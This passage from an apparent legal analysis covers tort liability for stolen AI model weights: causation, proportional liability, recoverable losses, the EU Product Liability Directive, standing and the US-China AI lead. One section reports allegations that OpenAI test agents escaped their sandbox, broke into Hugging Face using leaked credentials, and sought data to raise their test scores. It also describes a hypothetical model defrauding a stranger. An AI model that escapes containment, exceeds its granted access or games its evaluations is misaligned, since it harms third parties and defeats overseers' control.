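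Counting attacks also leaves out how bad they were. If the 250 expected attacks would have cost only $4 million each because a weaker model locks fewer files, the added harm rises from $750 million to $1 billion. Each of those 250 victims then has a claim for the extra $1 million, if there is evidence that the stolen model made the attack worse.

### Attacks that the theft brought forward

The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has long objected to reading such fractions as the probability that an exposure caused a particular person's illness. In a 1999 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, he argued that the calculation counts the extra cases but leaves out people who would have become ill anyway but became ill sooner because of the exposure. The exposure harmed them too, so the true probability of causation can be higher than the fraction.

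The gang's victims raise the same problem. Suppose the gang attacked a hospital in month two using the stolen model, but would have attacked it in month seven without the model. The eight-month total is the same either way, so the calculation counts this hospital as part of the baseline. If the theft brought forward 60 of the 250 baseline attacks in this way, it affected those 60 victims plus the 150 beyond the baseline. That is 210 of the 400 victims, or 52.5%, which would meet the more-likely-than-not test.

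Greenland's point is of limited help to victims. They cannot tell from total numbers how many attacks the theft brought forward, so they would need evidence about the gang's plans, such as a list of targets with dates. And a hospital that would have lost $5 million five months later anyway has lost only the use of that money for five months, which is worth about $125,000 at 6% interest.

The hospital's patients are in a different position, because an attack in month two harms the people being treated then, most of whom would have gone home long before month seven. A patient killed in that attack would not have been killed without the theft, even though the theft may have spared someone else in month seven. A patient's claim for physical injury can therefore be strong even when the hospital's own claim for the same attack is nearly worthless.

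### The defence that an open model would have done it

A developer will argue that the gang could have done the same damage with an open-weight model. For attacks in the first eight months, this is a question of fact, and the test results above show how much the answer depends on the type of attack. After that, the argument seems easy to make, because an equivalent model was free to download.

Plaintiffs can answer with the law on multiple sufficient causes. The standard example is two fires that merge and burn down a house when either would have been enough. If each person who started a fire could blame the other, the owner would get nothing. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court let a jury hold a railroad liable for its fire even though that fire had merged with others. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary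 of US law by the American Law Institute, treats each of two such acts as a cause, even if one was innocent.

Read literally, this covers an attack in month ten. The careless storage and the publication of the open model both happened, and either alone would have allowed the attack. It doesn't matter that the publication was lawful. But the gang never used the open model, whereas in the standard example both fires reach the house.

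An unused alternative is more like what lawyers call a preempted cause. If a gunman shoots and kills a man who has just drunk a fatal dose of poison, the gunman caused the death, because the poison had no time to work. This too favors the plaintiff on causation, but the damages still depend on what would have happened to the victim otherwise. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a bridge, touched an electric wire and died. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that if he would have fallen to his death anyway, the power company owed little or nothing for the loss of his future earnings.

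A court that followed *Dillon* would probably award very little for an attack in month ten, because the victim would have had the same locked files on the same day even without the theft. The defence should succeed against most of the late claims, whether the court treats it as a question of causation or of damages. The developer would still need evidence that the gang could and would have switched to another model. Showing that a comparable model was available on a website would not be enough if the gang had spent months adapting its tools to the stolen one.

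The rule on multiple causes fits much better if two developers are careless, spies steal comparable models from both, and the gang has copies of each. Neither developer should then escape liability by pointing out that the gang could have used the other's model.

### Paying each victim a share

Economists and lawyers have proposed proportional liability as an alternative to the all-or-nothing rule. Each victim receives the loss multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. With 400 attacks, each victim gets 37.5% of $5 million, or $1.875 million, and the developer pays $750 million in total, which equals the added harm. With 600 attacks, each gets about $2.9 million, and the total of $1.75 billion again equals the added harm.

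David Rosenberg made the case for this in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1984. He was writing about toxic substances that injure thousands of people, and wanted courts to deal with such claims together. In a 1985 economic analysis, *Uncertainty over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, Steven Shavell argued that an all-or-nothing rule gives companies the wrong incentives. In our example, security that cut the number of attacks from 600 to 490 would prevent $550 million of harm but save the developer $3 billion in damages, while a further cut to 400 would prevent another $450 million of harm and save the developer nothing.

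Proportional liability divides the money unfairly. The 250 victims whom the gang would have attacked anyway are paid for losses the theft did not cause, and the other 150 receive much less than they lost. But the all-or-nothing rule is no better at identifying the 150. With 400 attacks it pays no one, and with 600 it pays every victim in full, including the 250 who would have been attacked anyway.

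US courts have rarely adopted proportional liability in judgments. It has had more influence on settlements, where the parties can agree on any division. Judge Jack Weinstein discussed it at length in 1984 when he gave preliminary approval to a $180 million settlement for veterans exposed to Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam. In England, the House of Lords went further in *Barker v Corus* (2006) and made negligent employers pay for an asbestos cancer in proportion to the risk each had created. Parliament restored full liability for that cancer within months.

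Market-share liability is better known but fits this case less well. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women sued over DES, a drug that their mothers had taken during pregnancy and that many companies had made to the same formula. The women knew that DES had harmed them but not which company had made the pills, so the California Supreme Court let them recover from each company according to its share of the market. The gang's victims know whose model the gang stole, but not whether they would have escaped harm without the theft. The publisher of an open model may also have done nothing wrong, so there is no reason to make it pay a share.

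*Sindell* could help if two developers had lost similar models and nobody could tell which one the gang had used in an attack. But a thief has no sales figures, so the court could not divide damages by market share, as *Sindell* did. It would need another measure, such as each developer's share of the attacks in which investigators had identified the model.

Victims might also claim for the loss of a chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), a late diagnosis had cut a cancer patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. The Washington Supreme Court let the family sue even though he would probably have died even with a timely diagnosis. States that accept such claims usually award the value of the lost chance, which in *Herskovits* would be 14% of the full loss.

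In our scenario, this doctrine yields little compensation. Suppose the gang could have attacked any of 10,000 organizations, and the theft raised each one's chance of being attacked from 2.5% to 4%. Each one's chance of escaping fell by 1.5 percentage points, a loss worth $75,000. If only the 400 actual victims can claim, the developer pays $30 million. The developer would pay the full $750 million only if all 10,000 claimed, including the 9,600 the gang never attacked, but courts do not generally compensate people for a risk that never led to harm. Many courts also confine the doctrine to medical malpractice, where the patient had entrusted the doctor with the chance that was lost.

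### Weil and Ramakrishnan on proving causation

Legal scholars disagree about whether negligence law can handle such uncertainty. Ramakrishnan reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants strict liability for harm from advanced AI, thinks plaintiffs will struggle to show that a developer's carelessness caused their injury. If a developer tested a model too little and the model then gave dangerous advice, the plaintiff has to show that more testing would have prevented it. This may be impossible, since nobody can trace what happens inside the model. Under strict liability, the plaintiff would only have to show that the model caused the harm.

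Ramakrishnan replies that courts have dealt with this kind of problem before. When a company fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that a warning would have helped, so many courts presume that people heed warnings. In asbestos cases, courts drastically changed the usual causation standard, which would have defeated most claims. He adds that juries usually decide carelessness and causation together in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness can make up for weak evidence of causation. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was last seen more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing, and the captain did not turn back to search for him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court awarded full damages.

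Ramakrishnan seems to have the better argument about the theft itself. Investigators can work out whether stronger security would have stopped the spies by examining passwords, access records and network traffic, without understanding how the model works internally. If records are missing because the developer kept them poorly, a court has good reason to give the plaintiff the benefit of the doubt.

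The baseline is harder for both of them. Under strict liability, the victims would not have to prove that better security would have stopped the theft, but they would still have to show that the gang would not have attacked them with an open model. On the figures above, 400 victims with an attributable fraction of 37.5% would also lose under Weil's rule.

The rules Ramakrishnan describes work best when evidence is missing. Some courts even make a careless defendant disprove causation. That would help the victims greatly if nobody could estimate the baseline, but a developer with good statistics could meet the burden by showing a 62.5% chance that any given attack would have happened anyway. A court could still let a sympathetic jury decide, as in *Gardner*, but the award would then be $2 billion for $750 million of added harm.

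The developer often has the best evidence of how much harm the theft added, since it can test its own model against open ones before anyone steals it. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from studying the dangers of their products, because the results may help a plaintiff prove causation. If a developer finds that its unreleased model is far better at hacking than any free model, that result is the best evidence that the gang would have done little harm with open models. If the developer never runs the comparison, the victims may have to reconstruct it years later from a copy of the model and whatever the police found on the gang's computers.

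## Which injured people and businesses can recover

A victim who proves that the theft caused the attack must also show a kind of loss that negligence law compensates. People who suffer physical injury have the best claims against the developer, followed by owners of damaged property. Businesses that only lost money usually recover nothing, and so do people who have so far only faced a higher risk of attack.

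### People physically hurt

A patient's main difficulty is evidence. In 2019 Teiranni Kidd gave birth at Springhill Medical Center in Alabama while a ransomware attack kept the fetal monitor's readings from the nurses' station. The umbilical cord was around her daughter's neck, and the baby suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. Kidd sued the hospital, which denied responsibility. Her case relied on text messages in which the obstetrician wrote that she would have performed a cesarean section if she had seen the readings.

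Few patients have evidence like that. In 2020 ransomware closed the emergency department of a hospital in Düsseldorf, and an ambulance had to take a 78-year-old woman to another city, where she died. German prosecutors considered charging the hackers over her death, but concluded she had been so ill that she would probably have died anyway.

Statistics on deaths during ransomware attacks are not enough for a patient's family to recover. The health researchers Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated in 2023 that about 3 in 100 Medicare patients in US hospitals normally die there, and that a ransomware attack raises this to about 4 in 100. If three of every four deaths during an attack would have happened anyway, the attributable fraction is 25%, which is too low for a family to recover without other evidence. The family needs the patient's own records, showing for example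 that a scan came six hours late.

A patient who sues the developer has to prove that the theft led to the attack and that the attack led to the injury. If a jury thinks each is 70% likely, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 49%, so the patient should narrowly lose. But jurors rarely multiply probabilities, and a sympathetic patient would often win such a case.

How much the patient collects also depends on how the US state divides the damages among the defendants. Suppose a jury awards $10 million and assigns 50% of the blame to the gang, 30% to the developer and 20% to the hospital, which had no working backups. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $10 million from the developer. If each defendant pays only its own share, the patient gets $3 million from the developer and $2 million from the hospital, and will probably never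 collect the gang's $5 million. Many US states mix the two systems, and they differ on whether a jury can assign a share of the blame to a deliberate criminal.

### Owners of damaged property

In 2014 Germany's federal cybersecurity agency reported that hackers had broken into a steel mill's control systems and prevented a blast furnace from shutting down properly, which caused massive damage. If a gang used a stolen model to do this, the mill's owner could claim repair costs and the profits lost while the furnace was out of use, because those losses follow from damage to the owner's own property.

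Ransomware usually leaves the machines intact and locks the files. US courts disagree about whether that is physical damage, although their rulings mostly concern insurance policies. In *National Ink & Stitch v. State Auto* (2020), a federal court in Maryland held that an embroidery business had suffered a physical loss when an attack left its computers slower and less useful. In *EMOI Services v. Owners Insurance* (2022), the Ohio Supreme Court held that ransomware could not physically damage a company's software, because software has no physical existence.

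If a court applied the Ohio view to negligence, even a hospital that the gang attacked directly would have suffered pure economic loss. That view seems too narrow, because the hospital owns the computers it cannot use, and courts have long protected owners against interference with the use of their goods. But the developer would certainly make the argument, and it could remove a large share of the total harm from the case.

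### Businesses that only lost money

The leading federal case on pure economic loss, like that of the shop whose supplier is down, is *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). A dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller, and the company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks. The Supreme Court denied the charterer compensation because it had only a contract with the ship's owner. According to Ramakrishnan, the rule against recovery for pure economic loss predates this case and is still very much in force.

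Courts have applied the rule against recovering purely financial losses to whole neighborhoods. *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001) arose after part of a Manhattan office tower's wall collapsed and the city closed the surrounding streets. A delicatessen half a block away had to shut for five weeks. New York's highest court held that the building's owners owed no duty of care to businesses that had lost only income.

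The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) arose from a leak at an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles that lasted about four months and drove thousands of residents from their homes. Local businesses lost their customers, but the California Supreme Court unanimously refused them compensation. Residents, many of whom reported headaches and nosebleeds, had stronger claims. In 2021 the gas company and its parent agreed to pay up to $1.8 billion to settle the claims of about 35,000 people.

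A business can sometimes recover only part of what it loses through someone else's carelessness. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut the power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered £368 for metal spoiled in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but not the £1,767 it would have earned on four more melts while the power was off. German law also gives little protection against financial loss caused by carelessness. French law has no general bar on recovering such losses, but the plaintiff must show that the loss was certain and directly caused.

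Courts have disagreed about the rule in hacking cases. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole card details from a supermarket chain, and the customers' banks sued the chain for the cost of replacing cards and repaying stolen money. A federal appeals court held that the banks could not recover, partly because the card networks' contracts already dealt with such losses. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court let 62,000 employees sue their employer after thieves stole their data and used it to file false tax returns. But the employer had required them to provide the data, whereas the developer has had no dealings with the gang's victims.

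### Testing the reasons for the rule

Courts generally deny recovery for purely financial loss because they fear unlimited liability. An accident damages a finite amount of property, but the financial effects spread from a supplier to its customers and then to their employees and landlords. That concern applies to stolen weights, because a gang can run the same model against computers anywhere, and locking one supplier's computers can stop thousands of shops from trading. Even a rich developer might be unable to pay for every lost sale. The concern is weaker for the gang's direct victims who lose only money, because they are easier to count.

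A second argument is that businesses can protect themselves by contract or insurance. A shop can negotiate with its supplier over who bears the cost of a shutdown, but it can't bargain with an AI developer it has never heard of. Cyber insurance often covers little. After a worldwide computer failure in July 2024, the insurer Parametrix estimated that US Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft had lost $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has also required cyber policies to exclude some attacks backed by foreign governments. A gang's attacks might still be covered, but the insurer would have a reason to ask where the gang got its model.

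Economists add that when one business loses profit, other businesses often gain some of it. Suppose the gang disables a payment company, and 3,000 shops lose $10,000 each in profit. If rival shops pick up $24 million of that $30 million, society has lost only $6 million, and making the developer pay $30 million would overstate the harm. The legal scholar William Bishop defended the rule on this ground in 1982.

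This argument is weaker when an attack hits all the rivals at once. In June 2024 ransomware shut down CDK Global, which supplied software to about 15,000 North American car dealers. Anderson Economic Group estimated that the dealers lost about $1 billion. Buyers could not easily switch dealers, because competing dealers often used the same software. Many presumably bought their cars a few weeks later, so the social loss was smaller than the dealers' loss, but probably not close to zero.

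New Jersey allows an exception based on who was foreseeably at risk. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), a dangerous chemical leaked from a railroad tank car near Newark airport. The authorities evacuated the area, and an airline lost flights and bookings for 12 hours. The New Jersey Supreme Court let the airline sue because the defendants had reason to expect harm to a particular, identifiable group of businesses. Few other courts have followed the decision.

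The shop would probably lose in New Jersey too. The railroad could tell that the terminal near its yard was at risk, but the developer cannot know which supplier a gang will attack or which shops buy from it. A business might do better if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could break into one widely used program. The program's users would then be a group the developer had reason to worry about.

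### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No hacker was involved, but the incident shows how courts treat a software company whose mistake costs many people money.

| Plaintiff and defendant | Main claim | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Delta Air Lines against CrowdStrike | Gross negligence and computer trespass | A Georgia judge let most of the case proceed in May 2025 |
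| Passengers against Delta | Breach of contract over refunds | A federal judge let some of the claims proceed in May 2025 |
| Passengers against CrowdStrike | Negligence | A federal judge dismissed the case in June 2025 |
| Shareholders against CrowdStrike | Securities fraud | A federal judge dismissed the case in January 2026 |

Delta canceled about 7,000 flights after a faulty CrowdStrike update and put its losses at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyer said Delta's customer contract and Georgia law would limit any award to single-digit millions. Delta is trying to avoid that limit by proving gross negligence, a much more serious failure than ordinary carelessness. It alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer.

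The passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so their position was much like the shop's. The judge did not decide whether they could recover for pure economic loss. He held that a federal law deregulating airlines overrode their claims because the claims concerned airline services. That law would not block claims by most victims of a ransomware gang. But the passengers got further with their claims against Delta, which had sold them tickets, and the shop might also do better by suing its supplier.

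The shareholders lost because they had not adequately alleged that CrowdStrike meant to deceive them about its testing.

### Ramakrishnan's wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan thinks the rule leaves some victims of AI without a remedy they should have. He imagines a model that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. The developer failed to test for this, but the stranger has no negligence claim because he lost only money. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose trained parrot escapes and seems to predict the markets. People who lose money on the parrot's tips cannot sue the trader, even if their losses were foreseeable.

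His solution is a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a human did them. He points out that many developers have already promised governments to guard against such behavior. He also thinks that making the agent gives them a special responsibility for it. He cites *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank over an employee it should have known was a fraud risk.

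It is unclear whether this duty would cover a stolen model. Ramakrishnan rejects a general duty not to help others commit fraud, because a coding teacher should not normally have to pay for a student's crimes. The developer could claim to be like the teacher. But if the gang only gives the model a list of hospitals and the model breaks in by itself, the model is doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. The proposal is worded in terms of releasing agents, though at one point Ramakrishnan also mentions a developer that loses control of its model.

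The gang has also removed the model's safeguards. He is unsure whether the publisher of an open model should be liable after someone else removes them, because the cost of liability might end open publication. That concern does not apply to a developer that meant to keep its weights secret. The proposal could therefore be extended to help a hospital that the gang attacked and that lost only money. It would do little for the shop, because he does not want a general duty to prevent economic loss.

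### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU has chosen to extend products liability instead. Its new directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it expressly counts software as a product. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the directive is likely to make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software. A victim does not have to prove carelessness, and a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the technical questions are too difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective or caused the harm.

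The directive compensates only individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It does not cover property or data used only for work, or financial loss on its own. A patient could therefore claim for an injury and a family for its lost photographs, but neither the hospital nor the shop could claim anything.

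None of them could easily use it against our developer. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market, and the spies took the model before its release. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU's Court of Justice explained that a similar defence in the old directive mainly covered cases where someone other than the producer had taken the product out of the manufacturing process. That describes a theft almost exactly, so EU law, though it treats software as a product, reaches the same result as Ramakrishnan's reading of US law. If the stolen model had already been on sale, the developer could still argue that it never supplied the gang's copy and that the defect was in its security, not in the model.

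The patient may have a better claim against whoever sold the hospital its software. Under the directive, a company that sells defective software is no less liable to the victim when a hacker exploits the defect. So if the gang got in through a defect in a commercial program, the program's maker might have to pay while the developer of the stolen model did not. Victims who want to sue the developer would have to rely on each country's ordinary negligence law. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make such claims easier when they involve AI, but abandoned it in 2025.

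US courts are unlikely to go further than the EU here. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful would probably not impose strict liability on AI makers.

### People merely put at risk

A theft of model weights raises the risk of attack for far more organizations than are actually attacked. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law, fearing that the government would intercept their calls. Some had paid to travel abroad so they could speak to people in person instead. The Supreme Court held that the feared harm had to be "certainly impending", and that the plaintiffs could not create standing by spending money to avoid a speculative danger.

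A hospital that buys better security after hearing of the theft is in a similar position. It has a stronger case if the gang is already attacking hospitals like it, since the Court has also accepted a "substantial risk" of harm as enough in some cases.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made damages for risk even harder to get. The credit agency TransUnion had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and had sent businesses misleading reports about 1,853 of them. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages over the reports. No one outside TransUnion had seen the errors in the other 6,332 people's files. A risk that has not yet caused harm cannot support damages by itself, though it can support an injunction if the harm is imminent enough.

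Lower courts disagree about whether people can sue when hackers have stolen their data but not yet misused it. Some courts allow these suits if the thieves targeted the data and have already misused some of what they stole. These plaintiffs can at least show that the thieves have their data. Stolen model weights don't identify future victims, so nobody can show that the theft singled them out.

People who object to AI in general have more difficulty establishing standing to sue. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (Midpage, 2025), a Hawaii resident who campaigns for AI safety asked a federal court to stop OpenAI from offering its products there until it adopted safety measures. He alleged harm to the whole state's economy, culture and safety. The court found that he lacked standing but let him rewrite most of his claims. State courts do not have to follow federal standing rules, and some let more people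 sue.

Medical monitoring offers a possible way to compensate for risk. In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson* (1987), a town's landfill had polluted the well water of 339 residents. The New Jersey Supreme Court upheld about $8.2 million for medical checks, which had a price, but refused to compensate them for their higher risk of disease, which nobody could value. Other courts are more cautious. In *Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997), the US Supreme Court refused to award a railroad worker a lump sum for medical checks after heavy exposure to asbestos, partly because tens of millions of people might have had some exposure.

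By analogy, a hospital could claim the cost of extra network monitoring for the eight months before an equivalent open model appears. It would have to show that the theft significantly increased its risk and that it needed measures beyond those it should have taken anyway. Both are hard to prove, because any hospital with an internet connection is already exposed to attacks and good practice already calls for monitoring. Another obstacle to the claim is that the cost is pure economic loss.

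The sums could also be very large: if 6,000 US hospitals each spent $200,000, the total would be $1.2 billion, compared with $750 million of added harm in the earlier example with 400 attacks. Some of that spending would prevent attacks, but a court could reasonably worry that the precautions cost more than the harm they were meant to prevent. Monitoring claims would make more sense for a small group, such as hospitals that police had found on the gang's target list.

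### Why class actions struggle

A class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, may be hard to bring even when a theft has thousands of victims. For a damages class in federal court, the questions that all members share must outweigh those that differ from member to member. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a settlement class that could have included hundreds of thousands of people exposed to asbestos. They had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, and some were dying while others were still healthy.

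Some important questions have the same answer for every victim of a stolen model, whether a patient in Ohio or a factory in Texas. These include whether the developer was careless and whether better security would have stopped the spies. But whether the gang would have attacked a particular victim anyway, using an open model, depends on the date and method of the attack. The patient also has to prove a medical injury, the factory may have ignored warnings to fix its software, and Ohio and Texas law differ. After *TransUnion*, every class member must also have standing to receive damages.

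The victims may even have opposing interests. In the earlier example, those attacked in the first four months could show that the theft had probably caused their losses, but later victims could not. The early victims therefore want a separate group and full payment, while the later ones want a single average or a settlement that pays everyone something. In *Amchem*, the Court objected to a similar conflict between people who were already sick and people who might become sick later.

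A judge could certify a class only for the shared questions and leave the rest to individual trials, so the evidence on the developer's security would be presented only once. Judge Richard Posner opposed this approach in *In re Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1995), a case brought by hemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 cases already tried, and he objected that a class trial would let one jury decide the fate of an industry. Companies facing that risk might settle even weak claims. His objection seems less convincing for a theft of weights, because only one developer is on trial and many separate juries could reach contradictory verdicts about the same security failures.

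The more likely outcome is multidistrict litigation, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many separate lawsuits. This happened after hackers exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, in 2023 and stole data from thousands of organizations. Each plaintiff still has to prove their own case, but they share the cost of obtaining documents and hiring experts, and a few test trials can show what the other claims are worth. This works best for people with large claims, such as badly injured patients, because a business that lost $10,000 can rarely afford to prove its individual losses.

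### LASST v. OpenAI and the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, so an AI developer harmed a third party's computers although nobody had stolen its weights. *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts the allegations. OpenAI was testing a model's hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and the agents escaped the test environment. They used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's servers, and gained administrative access to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. About 700 agents were involved, apparently seeking data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

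On September 29 the New York nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST did not own the computers that the agents broke into. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices if they lost money or property as a result. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated the state's anti-hacking statute.

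According to Bot Mutiny, LASST claims it was injured because its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the hack. This argument would be difficult to make in federal court, because the US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that a group cannot gain standing by spending money to oppose something it dislikes.

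California's courts are more receptive. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. Time spent preparing the lawsuit did not count. LASST has a plausible case for standing under this decision, but it reports fewer hours, and OpenAI could argue that briefing people about AI incidents is such a group's normal work.

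LASST also has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports LASST's allegation that employees or officers either knew of the access or were willfully blind to it. OpenAI's late discovery of the attack helps its defence. But OpenAI had at least a warning if, as the complaint also alleges, it took a compromised part of the test system offline on July 5 and resumed the tests two days later, less than a week before the attack on Hugging Face.

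A California law in force since January 2026 bars OpenAI from arguing in its defense that the AI acted on its own. The law would help victims of stolen weights less, because the developer would blame the human gang rather than the model.

The lawsuit would not compensate anyone for the hack. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants a court order barring unauthorized access by OpenAI or its agents, and does not seek damages. It does ask for attorneys' fees. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, but they can obtain court orders and the return of money the defendant took from them. If a similar group sued a developer over stolen weights, it might get an order to improve security, but the hospitals would still need to bring their own lawsuits to seek compensation.

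OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit", and no court appears to have ruled on it by early December 2026. In November, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over the hack.

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, since the agents broke into its machines and California's anti-hacking statute lets owners sue for their losses. It could seek damages for the work described in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which included rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials and bringing in outside forensic specialists. The company had found no tampering with its public models or datasets, so its provable costs may be modest.

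Hugging Face is not a party to LASST's suit and does not appear to have filed its own. It has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help its community build cyber defenses, and for the full record of what the agents did. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described the talks as good and said OpenAI had been a good partner before the hack. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that his company was too small to fight the leading AI companies in court.

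The $100 million is a bargaining position, not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses, and may well exceed what a court would award for the repairs. Hugging Face can ask for it because OpenAI has a reputation to protect and a business relationship with Hugging Face to keep. A developer would have no such relationship with most of a ransomware gang's victims.

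## Putting a price on a lost national lead

If the stolen weights reach developers in a rival country, which for US officials means China, the United States may also lose part of its lead. This could be the largest loss from the theft, but nobody can estimate with much confidence how many months of lead would be lost or what each month is worth.

### How far ahead the United States is

Researchers measure the lead in much the same way as the lag of open-weight models, by looking up when a US model first reached the best Chinese model's score. Epoch AI combines dozens of tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI, the US government's testing center, uses a similar method that comes from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task so that

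probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Methods of this kind can compare models that took different tests.

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) still cited the seven-month average in June. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat the best US models in a test of building web pages, while policymakers were taking comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month US lead.

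The estimates for 2026 depend heavily on the choice of tests:

| Chinese model | Tests | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | CAISI's own selection | 8 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek's selection | 2 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch's index | 4 to 5 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1 to 2 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on December 3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 | Raschka |

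CAISI (2026) chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that are not public, so its figure of eight months is more believable than DeepSeek's figure of two. Both figures for Kimi K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published in the pseudonymous newsletter scaling01 (2026). It favors Epoch's index because more than half of the other index consists of short coding problems and tasks for AI agents.

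The lead also varies by skill, so a country that had nearly lost its lead in web design could still be well ahead in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

### How many months a theft costs

These backward-looking figures measure how long ago US models were as good as China's are now. A theft raises the question of how long China would otherwise have needed to match the stolen model. scaling01 estimated this for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The estimate was almost nine months based on the trends of the two fastest Chinese developers, and 11 months based on the trend for China as a whole. Both are about twice the backward-looking gap.

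Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. The newsletter rates Mythos Preview about level with Claude Fable 5, and on the index that Raschka uses, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 by November 4, seven months after the announcement. The forecast used a different index, though, so this does not prove the forecast wrong.

The gap is also an upper limit on the loss. A thief who copies a model nine months ahead gets that model but not the ability to build the next one. The lead may shrink by only three or four months, or not at all if an intelligence service keeps the copy to itself.

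It would be hard to show afterward that a theft had shortened the lead. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank that promotes US competitiveness in technology, had this problem with distillation. Its *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic traced at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude to four Chinese companies. It also charts the gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index, which was about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. A later comparison put Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. According to Epoch AI, the best score rises by 14 points a year, so a 5-point gap equals about four months of progress.

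SCSP warns that this convergence does not prove copying was the cause, because the scores don't show how much of the gain came from Chinese engineers' own work and how much from distillation. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) thinks distillation explains less than many in Washington believe. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, which narrowed the gap to 3 points, mainly to a change in how DeepSeek trained it.

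Anthropic at least has records of the exchanges. After a theft of weights, the copying happens on the thief's own computers, and the victims may see only that a Chinese model has improved. Since Chinese models were improving anyway, an expert would need to estimate how good the model would have been without the theft. That estimate could easily be off by more than the three or four months in dispute.

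### Three ways to price the lost months

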